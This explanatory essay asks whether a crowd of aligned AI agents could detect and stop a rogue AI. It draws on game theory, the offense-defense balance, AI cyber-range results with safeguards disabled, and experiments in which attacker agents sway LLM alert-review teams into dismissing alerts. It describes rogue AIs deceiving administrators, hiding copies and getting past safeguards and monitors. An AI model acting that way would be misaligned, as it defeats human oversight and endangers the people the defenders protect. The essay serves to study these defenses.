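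The agents exchanged no messages, so a misleading colleague can't explain the result. But loafing differs somewhat from what Diekmann modelled. His players know what needs doing and would rather leave it to someone else, whereas a loafing model thinks less carefully. In a crowd that faces a rogue, loafing would do harm before an agent decides whether to act, when it has to notice the problem or judge a warning.

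*Aligning AI Teams* comes closer to the crowd in question because it studies cooperative teams in which every member had alignment training. It argues for giving one agent authority over the outcome, which agrees with 2025 work by Naumov and Tao. In Diekmann's terms, the designer picks in advance one of the N solutions in which exactly one agent acts. But the other agents then have a reason to think the matter is not their job, which is dangerous if the agent in charge is the rogue.

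### Lookouts, gates and walls

In Diekmann's game, one agent's effort is as good as a hundred agents'. Other defenses need everybody. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to the security of computer systems:

- Total effort: the result depends on the sum of the efforts, as when citizens build up a city wall together.
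- Weakest link: the result depends on the smallest effort, as when each citizen looks after one stretch of the wall and the enemy attacks the lowest.
- Best shot: the result depends on the largest effort, as when there are several walls and only the highest matters.

The defenders' total effort, weakest effort and best effort can all matter in a contest with a rogue. If they have to match the rogue's computing power, they pool their own, so total effort counts. If the rogue needs only one stolen password, the most careless agent decides the outcome. If the defenders need only one patch for a software flaw, the best attempt is enough.

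A simple example shows who free-rides in each case. Suppose the system fails with probability e^(−x) after x units of effort, so each further unit helps less than the last. An agent that values a working system at v and loses c for each unit of effort it puts in will want effort to continue until the probability of failure falls to c/v. An agent with v = 10c wants the system to work 90% of the time, while one with v = 5c is content with 80%.

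Under total effort, the keener agent does all the work needed to reach 90%. The other contributes nothing, because it already has more safety than it would have worked for on its own. Varian proves that, in general, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. If a hundred agents all have v = 10c, their combined effort still reaches only 90%, because each is satisfied at that level. If each counted the benefit to all hundred, they would add effort until the system failed only once in a thousand times.

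In the best-shot case, one agent again does the work and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, the agent content with 80% sets the level for everyone instead, because any effort above its level is wasted. Nobody can free-ride, because one agent's care can't replace another's. When the agents are identical, the best outcome they can reach by acting selfishly is also the best for the group. But they may not reach it. An agent that expects the others to be careless has no reason to be careful, so even zero effort by every agent is an equilibrium.

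Hirshleifer suggested that disasters approximate the weakest-link case, because the community may not survive unless each person does their duty. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free-riding under the weakest link and the most under best shot, as the theory predicted.

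The arrangement that gives agents the best incentives tends to give them the worst odds of success. If a hundred lookouts each have an independent 5% chance of spotting the rogue, the probability that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But if a hundred gates must all hold, and each independently holds 99% of the time, the probability of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or only 37%. Raising that to 99% would require each gate to hold 99.99% of the time.

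The lookouts' 99.4% chance of spotting the rogue depends on all of them looking and not sharing a blind spot. But lookouts are the most tempted to leave the work to others. If each looks only one time in ten, the chance drops to 39%. The guards at the gates are less tempted, but the rogue may be one of them, in which case the chance that every gate holds is zero.

When acting is harder for some agents than for others, a larger crowd is more likely to include both an unusually capable member and an unusually incapable one. Varian therefore finds that larger systems are more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link.

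The order in which agents act also affects the system's reliability. Under total effort, an agent that moves first can do nothing and leave the job to a second agent that cares less about it, which makes the system less reliable than if both had moved at once. Varian's remedy is to have the agent with the lower ratio of benefit to cost go first. It will contribute nothing, and the other agent will then do the work to its own higher standard. A large AI company that announced early that it would not police rogues could make the system less reliable by leaving the work to firms with less at stake.

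Varian also models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. If each unit of effort is less of a burden to the defender than to the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is more of a burden to the defender, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

### When the neighbours are careless

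An agent may neglect even its own protection because others have neglected theirs. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, explain this with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs an airline 185, and a bomb exploding on its plane would cost it 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance of receiving a bomb in a transferred bag, which the first airline's screening wouldn't catch because nobody has time to check transferred bags.

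If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected loss of 200, which is more than the 185 it costs. If the other airline doesn't, dangerous bags still arrive by transfer, so screening only reduces the expected loss from 280 to 100. That saves 180, which is less than the cost. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, with an expected loss of 280 each. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, but when neither does, neither gains by starting alone.

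The incentive to protect oneself is weaker in a computer network, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. In the same model with the same numbers, if none of the other machines in a network of N is protected, protecting one's own is worth 200 × 0.9^(N−1), which is 180 with two machines, 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty. Agents that read each other's messages are in a similar position. An agent gains less from screening web pages for injected instructions if it trusts messages from colleagues that don't screen.

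A shared goal would solve the airlines' problem. An airline that screens alone ends up 5 worse off but reduces the other's expected loss by 80. An agent that counted both effects would screen whatever the other did. A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would make screening worthwhile for a selfish airline whatever the other did. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that airlines that screen could refuse bags from those that don't. This remedy spreads because each airline that joins makes exclusion worse for the rest.

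### Who punishes the shirkers?

Someone has to impose fines and refusals. Olson thought that large groups get their members to contribute only through coercion or through private rewards that shirkers don't receive. Unions, for example, pressed employers to hire only union members. But punishing a shirker is a burden, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Members can therefore free-ride on punishment just as they can on the original task, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Diekmann gives the example of a cartel in which one firm cuts its price. Every other firm wants the cheat punished but would rather another firm did it, so they face another volunteer's dilemma.

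Olson's history of unions describes one way a large group can overcome free-riding. Workers couldn't start a large union by making membership compulsory, because they had no organisation to enforce it. They could form a small local union voluntarily, since each member would get a large share of the benefit and people who know each other can shame a shirker. The small union could then make membership compulsory and grow or join with others. On this account, a few AI developers with a lot at stake might set up an enforcement body that thousands of firms could never have started together.

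Another way is for punishers to act only when there are enough of them. In many evolutionary models, individuals punish automatically and alone, so a rare punisher bears the full burden and loses out to those who never punish. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) instead models groups of 18 whose members first take a small loss to signal that they are willing to punish. If too few signal, nobody punishes, and those who signaled lose nothing more. If enough signal, they punish shirkers together.

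Punishers also lose less as more take part, because a target that faces many opponents is unlikely to hurt any of them. In the paper's main case, a lone punisher loses k, while n punishers lose k/n² each, or k/n in total. Ten punishers would therefore lose a hundredth of k each and a tenth of k between them.

Even so, punishers come out ahead only in groups that have exactly as many punishers as the threshold requires, because each one is needed there. In a group with more, any one of them could stop punishing and still benefit from the cooperation. When groups form at random, a population without punishers therefore stays that way unless enough punishers arrive together. Once they do, punishers and non-punishers can coexist indefinitely, and the average member does better than in a population with no punishers. If group members are about as closely related as geneticists find hunter-gatherers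 to be, punishment can spread even from a few individuals.

*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses a different solution, by Hauert and colleagues, in which individuals may opt out of the joint project. Those who opt out contribute nothing, receive nothing from it and live by some solitary activity. This option allows punishers to multiply when they are rare. Without it, punishers can eventually take over a population of shirkers, but that may take a very long time.

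A designer can build a willingness to punish into AI agents, so it doesn't have to evolve. The designer could also copy the threshold, and have each agent act against a shirker or a rogue once, say, five others have signalled that they will. In the model of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, signalling takes enough effort that nobody gains by doing it and then backing out. This deters an agent that only wants to save effort, but a rogue might willingly make that effort if backing out at the critical moment would leave the others one agent short.

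## Can defenders keep up with one attacker?

A crowd can lose even if every agent does its part, if doing damage takes fewer resources than preventing it. How strong the crowd has to be depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who expressed the balance as a ratio. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1.

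The ratio depends on the kind of attack, so there is no single answer to whether AI favours offense. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio also depends on how much the two sides spend. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that an attacker's $6 million would be just enough against a defender's $2 million, but the defender's second million may do far more than the first. Invaders can walk round a wall that covers half a border, but a wall along the whole border might stop them all. France fortified only part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap in 1940.

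### A hundred guards, two hundred doors

Suppose 100 aligned agents, each with one unit of resources, have to protect 200 targets, such as hospitals and power stations, from a rogue agent that also has one unit. The defenders have 100 times the rogue's resources, but they don't know where it will strike, so they spread their units evenly and each target gets half a unit. The rogue puts its whole unit into one attack. If the side with more resources at a target wins, the rogue can take any target it picks.

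More generally, let R be the defenders' total resources, T the number of targets and a the attacker's resources. Let B be the local advantage of defending, so that an attacker needs more than B times the force it meets. The defenders hold every target if

B × R/T ≥ a

In the example B is 1, so the left side is only 0.5. There is no rule of thumb for B with AI agents, but an old one for land warfare sets it at 3, because troops behind cover are harder to hit than troops in the open. At that value the hundred agents could hold up to 300 targets, which would be enough to cover all 200.

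If an attacker takes over one hospital out of 200, the other 199 can learn from it. But if that hospital's computers store passwords to all the others, the defenders face the weakest-link problem, and losing one hospital may be enough to lose them all.

Early warning can reverse the result. Suppose 99 of the agents spread themselves evenly over the targets, which gives each target 0.495 units, and the hundredth stays in reserve. If a warning comes in time, the hundredth agent joins the defense of the threatened target, which then has 1.495 units against the rogue's one. A 1% reserve is then enough to turn certain defeat into victory. If only 90% of warnings come in time, the rogue still wins one attack in ten, and it may be able to keep trying.

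A rogue with ten units could attack ten places at once, so the crowd would need ten agents in reserve. The rogue could also fake an attack to draw the reserve away. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that made the German army spread out over many plausible beaches.

AI agents held in reserve can cross the world in a second, but they need permission to act when they arrive. A bank's agent can't log in to a hospital's network to help defend it unless the hospital has agreed, and a hospital under attack has little time to negotiate.

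The crowd also has to finish before the attack does. If A is the time from the first visible sign of an attack to the point where nobody can undo the harm, the defenders need

time to notice + time to agree + time to act < A

Suppose defenders take one hour to notice an attack, six to agree on a response because people have to approve it, and two to act. They would stop a 20-hour attack with 11 hours to spare. If AI makes everything except the human approval ten times faster, the attack takes two hours and the defense takes 6.3, so the defenders lose by more than four hours. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance what an agent may do without human approval.

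### When both sides get better tools

Powerful AI will help both attackers and defenders. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, growth on both sides favours offense at first and defense later in many conflicts.

The example of the hundred agents shows why, with one more assumption. Soldiers crowded into one spot eventually get in each other's way, so suppose that no more than one unit is useful at any one target. If both sides double their resources, every target has a full unit of defense. The rogue has two units but can use only one against any target, so it no longer wins anywhere.

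Their model of software works similarly. A program contains N flaws that nobody knows about. An attacker and a defender both search it, and each finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort. A flaw that only the attacker has found is called a "zero day", because the developers have had no days to fix it. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's enough to find D, the expected number of zero days is

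min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws that the defenders have missed. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the overlap grows faster than the attacker's list, and the number the defenders have missed falls. Buterin's hope that superhuman bug-finders will make software safe fits the bottom of the table, but a world at the second row has not yet passed the peak in flaws that only the attacker has found.

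A crowd much stronger than the rogue does better, though not perfectly. If the defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws and the rogue finds 10, the rogue can still expect to find one that they missed, which may be all it needs.

The model assumes that developers fix every flaw as soon as they know of it and that nobody writes new ones in the meantime. Both assumptions make the defenders look more effective than they would be. The model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a rogue that is a copy of the defenders' own model is likely to find flaws they have already fixed. Correlation may therefore help the defenders here, although it makes a crowd of lookouts less reliable.

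A conflict eventually turns in the defender's favour only if the defender can cover every route of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. Suppose it fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. Then 4% of the missiles get through, so if both sides buy more and the attack grows from 100 missiles to 1,000, the ship takes 40 hits instead of 4. An email filter that stops 96% of fraudulent messages has the same weakness when a rogue can send ten times as many.

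The two researchers leave reinforcements out of the simple models. They report that the pattern still holds when the invasion model includes reinforcements, and they suspect it also holds for conflicts fought over several rounds, though they haven't explored this in depth.

### What the rogue may do and the others may not

So far both sides have had the same weapons. In the discussion of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a 2022 series by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Max Ra commented on a passage about the advantages that out-of-control AIs would have over good ones. They wouldn't have to coordinate different people, and they could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts.

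Defenders may struggle to keep up partly because destruction is often easier than protection. The defenders of a power station have to keep the electricity flowing while they fight off an attack, but the attacker may not care if the station breaks. This advantage depends on what the rogue agent wants. If it plans to run its own computers on the station's electricity, it also needs the station to keep working.

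People may also refuse to give good AIs the powers a strong defense requires. To stop an attack wherever it begins, defensive agents might have to read private messages, change code on other people's machines and cut suspects off from the internet. People can't be sure which AIs are aligned, and an AI with all that access would be very dangerous if it went rogue. Refusing is therefore reasonable, but it weakens aligned agents as much as it would a misaligned one, so even a fully aligned crowd could be too weak to stop an attacker.

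Good AIs also obey laws and orders that a rogue ignores. This already affects human defenders who use AI. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If a defensive agent crashes a hospital's server by mistake, it harms the patients it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker's agent that does the same has perhaps wasted one opportunity. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve the defensive agent's actions, which takes time. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep pace.

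Despite these asymmetries, the law also gives aligned agents advantages. They can rent computers openly, read the source code of the systems they protect, call the police and ask a cloud provider to close the rogue's account. A rogue has to get such help by theft or deceit, and each attempt may expose it.

The crowd can also attack. If computers are easy to break into, so are the rogue's, and the rogue then has to defend itself alone against a hundred attackers. But the crowd has to know where the rogue is running. Easy offense mostly helps the side that is better hidden, and a rogue can keep spare copies on machines that nobody suspects, while banks and hospitals have fixed addresses.

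### If the rogue wants everyone dead

An attacker seems to have a bigger advantage when its goal is human extinction than when it has other goals. It doesn't need a plan for governing anyone afterwards, and the defenders can't learn from a defeat. The defenders also have to keep winning, and a 1% risk of losing each year compounds to about 63% over a century.

But to kill everyone, the rogue has to succeed everywhere. If the 200 targets were shelters and each had an independent 5% chance of surviving an attack, at least one would survive more than 99.99% of the time. A rogue may also need people to run power stations and repair computers until machines can do it, which would give the defenders time if they have noticed that something is wrong.

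The calculation about shelters depends almost entirely on the assumption that they fail independently. If all 200 have the same air filter, a germ that gets through one may get through all of them. And if a few thousand people survived in shelters, humanity would have avoided extinction, but the rogue would still be unchecked and could try again. There is more reason for hope when the shelters differ and when the survivors, or AIs on their side, can still fight back.

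### Software, germs and persuasion

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) replies to predictions that AI will upset the balance between attackers and defenders. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, he points out that attackers and defenders in computing and biology have become vastly more capable over the last century, yet the balance hasn't shifted substantially. He also notes that attacks haven't become more common relative to use of the technology.

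Part of the evidence is a graph of death rates in war, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that this is less reassuring than it looks, because deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, but no country has used them in war since 1945, so a graph of deaths barely shows the change.

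*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* compares fears of a massive shift in that balance with the "peak oil" scare, when many books predicted that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. Expensive oil gave people reasons to drill for more and burn less. In the same way, damaging attacks give people reasons to pay for better defenses. This argument works well for burglary or ransomware, where victims can adapt after a bad year, but poorly for an attack that leaves nobody able to adapt.

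Software looks the most promising of the three domains for defenders. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once a developer has written a patch, copying it to a million machines takes almost no effort. Defenders still have to find the flaws, write the patches and get everyone to install them before an attacker gets in.

A pathogen released by an attacker copies itself, but factories have to make a vaccine and nurses have to inject it into each person. A crowd of AIs might design the vaccine in an afternoon and still be months late, so defenses that people install beforehand, such as air-cleaning equipment and sensors, matter more against disease than quick reactions.

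Persuasion is harder to assess. Defenders can't patch people as they patch software, and they can't list everything that might fool someone. A rogue AI may need to deceive only one administrator. An honest AI could warn the administrator, who would then have to decide which AI to believe. Still, the more people a rogue tries to deceive, the more likely one of them will report it.

The rogue can choose among these domains just as it chose among the 200 targets, while the crowd has to guard them all. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* similarly argues that generic defensive AIs could protect against most kinds of attack, but that attackers will probably have the advantage in some kinds if nobody deploys those defenses.

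### When attacking doesn't pay

Defenders don't have to be able to stop every attack if they can make attacking a bad bet. Let G be what an attacker gains if it gets away with an attack, P the penalty if the others catch it, and d the probability that they do. An attack is worth trying only if

(1 − d) × G > d × P

If the penalty equals the gain, the others have to catch the attacker more than half the time to deter it. If the penalty is nine times the gain, catching it slightly more than one time in ten is enough. Bigger attacks usually involve more steps and more victims, so they are harder to hide. Deterrence can therefore keep a world of many powers stable without one ruler, as long as the others can identify the attacker and are willing to punish it.

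Deterrence may not work on a rogue AI. The threat of punishment won't deter it if it has copies that nobody can find, and if it seized total power, nobody could punish it. Deterrence therefore works best on AIs that have something to lose and can't seize total power.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defense has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. A moderate offensive advantage is the worst case, since both states have to buy many weapons and any war is large. A very strong offensive advantage is less bad because war, though likely, tends to be short and do little damage. That last result offers little reassurance about a rogue AI, since humans could permanently lose even a short war.

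### Breaking in has become cheap

The best recent evidence about strength comes from computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

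Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The hypothetical defenders who needed nine hours to notice, agree and act would have been in time for the median run if those nine hours began when the run did, but they would have been too late for the fastest.

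However, nobody was trying to stop the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The testers had also switched off its cyber safeguards, so the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect what models do with safeguards on, as they are in public use. That is less reassuring for a rogue agent, which may have lost its safeguards or found a way around them.

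The test therefore shows that good preventive security alone won't keep out the best models. It doesn't measure how they would fare against a crowd of AI defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that monitoring would help. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the firm's challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attack had three stages and the model had an independent 52% chance of evading the defenders at each, it would evade them at all three about 14% of the time. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

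### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, reports flaws to the maintainers and keeps a public ledger.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the ledger listed 37,966 findings by November 2, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's review, which Poireault (2026) covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted a further 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

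The 217 fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, but this figure makes the maintainers look much slower than they are because it includes flaws that nobody had told them about. They had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer count, from late November, of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 (12%) confirmed as patched. The ledger also omits many repairs because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without reporting it there.

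Even so, a flaw can remain dangerous after a defender finds it, because people can't check the backlog fast enough. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that by early October it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. The new service scans projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves the checking to maintainers, and says the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

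Having the authority to change code seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic says that more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems have been fixed, compared with 629 in other people's projects. The two kinds of issue may differ in difficulty, but a company can change its own code whenever it likes, while an outsider has to persuade a busy volunteer to accept a fix. A crowd of aligned agents would face that obstacle with almost all the code they tried to fix.

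### Forty-five agents look for flaws

One of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments of August 2026 tested whether agents search better together. Each of the 45 agents had its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents running the same model independently found 21.

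Much of the gap between the swarm and the independent agents comes from differences in token use and search scope rather than from teamwork. The swarm used 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm could also search anywhere, whereas the independent agents were restricted to each project's core code. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside that code. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to need a similar number of tokens per flaw.

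The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. For now, the strength of the model seems to matter at least as much as coordination. A swarm that ran Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found 41 flaws.

The two Mythos searches found only 12 flaws in common. If the swarm had been the defender and the independent agents the rogue, the rogue would have spent a quarter as much and found about a thirteenth as many flaws, but nine of those would have been flaws the defender missed.

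The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws remained. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws on the other list, or 57%. If that is typical of the core code, where the swarm found about 133 flaws, there were roughly 230 in all. The estimate is shaky because neither group searched at random. But the swarm was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that it was far from having found nearly all of them.

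### Have attackers taken advantage?

For most of 2026, attackers made little visible use of these flaws. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovered, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials were warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in early November, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws.

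Three weeks later, however, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers combined cheap, capable models with security testing tools, and mostly gained speed, scale and persistence. This is partly good news, because defenders already know how to fix such weaknesses. But a rogue agent may not need a new kind of attack while so many targets neglect basic security.

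After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. Anthropic, by contrast, plans from January 2027 to give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws before it publishes the details.

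Defenders can be quick when a flaw is serious enough. In late November 2021, Alibaba's cloud security team reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and Log4j's developers released a fix about two weeks later. Attackers still exploited the flaw on a large scale. A few volunteers could write the patch for everyone, but each organisation that ran the software had to install it.

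## Can the crowd tell who is rogue, or does the rogue sway the crowd?

A crowd strong enough to stop a rogue agent still has to identify it. Meanwhile, the rogue is talking to the others and may win them over before anyone objects. Most experiments on this problem use a committed minority, a few group members who promote one choice and never change their minds.

Magistrali and Shani put such a minority into a team of twelve alert reviewers, all run by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. In each round they drew twelve pairs at random. The two agents in a pair read the same alert, and each decided whether to escalate it to a human or dismiss it as harmless, without seeing the other's choice. Both choices then went into each agent's memory, which held only its last five encounters. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost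 50 for differing. After 15 rounds with only honest agents, they replaced one to six agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

Two of the alerts were borderline. In both, a large backup had gone to an approved vendor, and its size and timing matched earlier backups. In the first, a minor log line was missing, while in the second, the line had arrived late and matched the rest. A lone agent dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34%. This gap nearly disappeared when the prompt listed dismissal first. A team of honest agents dismissed the first alert about 26% of the time and the second about 54%.

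The team's ordering is more sensible, since the second alert is more excusable. But nobody could have predicted the gap by testing agents one at a time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found a starker case in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a game where agents try to choose the same word as their partner. Llama agents that individually leaned towards one word settled on the other in groups of six or more.

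### Forecasting an attack

Magistrali and Shani wanted to predict the effect of an attack by watching a team that nobody had attacked yet. They first measured a response curve, which gives the chance that an agent dismisses an alert for each number of dismissals it remembers. For the alert with the missing log line, the curve was:

| Dismissals by the last five partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
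| Chance that the agent dismisses | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% | 49% | 66% |

Suppose honest agents dismiss with probability m, and k of the twelve agents are attackers. An honest agent has eleven possible partners, so the chance that any one remembered partner dismissed the alert is

φ = (k + (11 − k) × m) / 11

If the five remembered choices are independent, the number of dismissals among them, d, follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the response curve g(d) over that distribution gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next:

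F(m) = Σ C(5, d) × φ^d × (1 − φ)^(5−d) × g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

The forecast is the fixed point, the value of m at which F(m) = m.

With three attackers, we can start by guessing that honest agents dismiss 25% of the time, roughly their rate before the attack. Dismissals then make up 5/11, or 45%, of remembered choices, and the curve gives an average dismissal rate of 31%. The extra dismissals also enter the agents' memories, so we put 31% back into the formula and get 33%. The next step gives 34%, where the rate settles.

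The main forecasts were for the other alert, and the researchers recorded them before running the attacks. These forecasts used a slightly simpler formula that counted an agent among its own possible partners, which changes them by at most about a percentage point.

| Attackers among the twelve | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
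| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

All three errors are below one percentage point, but the results span such a narrow range that a flat guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' standard of being within five points each time. The method did worse on the alert with the missing line. With six attackers, it forecast that honest agents would dismiss the alert 48% of the time at the end of a thirty-round attack, but they dismissed it 60% of the time.

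One attacker raised dismissal of the second alert only slightly, from about 54% to about 57%, a figure derived from the interpolations in the paper's appendix. Attackers' influence seems to depend on their share of the team. When a third of the members were attackers, the honest members dismissed the alert about 63% of the time, whether the team had 12, 24 or 48 members. A lone rogue should therefore have less influence in a larger crowd of this kind.

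A team counts as captured once at least three-quarters of its honest agents' latest choices are dismissals for three rounds in a row. A single attacker captured none of four teams within twenty rounds, and two attackers working together also captured none of four. Three attackers captured two of four teams, and six captured all four. But four runs are too few to rule out capture by a lone attacker. If one attacker captured a quarter of all teams, four runs would still show no capture 32% of the time.

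Capture doesn't prove that the honest agents followed the attackers either. A team that dismisses an alert 54% of the time will sometimes cross the threshold for capture by chance, and one of eight teams without attackers did. The researchers calculated that if each agent decided independently at the forecast rate, teams with three attackers would be captured in 2.5 of eight runs on average. They observed two captures.

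### Clear rules and close calls

The attackers had little effect when the right answer was clear. In another test, the prompt included a policy that forbade dismissing an alert if a required audit record was missing. An agent working alone dismissed such alerts less than 0.2% of the time and fully documented ones about 97% of the time. When half the team dismissed the forbidden case in every round without giving a reason, the honest half dismissed it 1.1% of the time, about the same as without attackers. Attackers that also gave a persuasive reason raised the rate to 4.9% but did not capture any team.

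Current models are also easier to sway on close calls. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which confederates gave an obviously wrong answer before the subject spoke. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, chose the missing word in a sentence. Each model answered the same question a hundred times alone, then a hundred times after reading that other participants had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

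If the model sometimes used that word unprompted, one other participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. If the word would have largely changed the sentence's meaning, even ten participants had almost no effect. With ten participants and a plausible word, the average rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

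Going along with a stranger's choice of adjective is harmless, and may be reasonable when both words fit. But a rogue agent could exploit the same tendency to sway close decisions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might move a model further than a single large step, though they didn't test this.

### Do honest agents gain by explaining themselves?

An agent that escalates an alert could also tell its partner why. To see whether this helps, Magistrali and Shani put three attackers into teams reviewing the alert with the missing log line. The attackers were labelled senior experts, and they gave a fixed argument for dismissing the alert in some teams and no argument in others.

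When honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons, attackers that gave no argument raised dismissal by 7 points, close to the roughly 9 points the response curve implies. Attackers that argued raised it by 21 points, so most of their influence came from the argument, which the curve doesn't account for.

Attackers that argued raised dismissal from 26% to 47% when honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons, but not when they could (43% without attackers, 41% with them). This difference appeared in all eight pairs of runs. It doesn't show that visible reasons are a good defense, because the honest agents had already talked each other into most of the extra dismissals before any attacker arrived.

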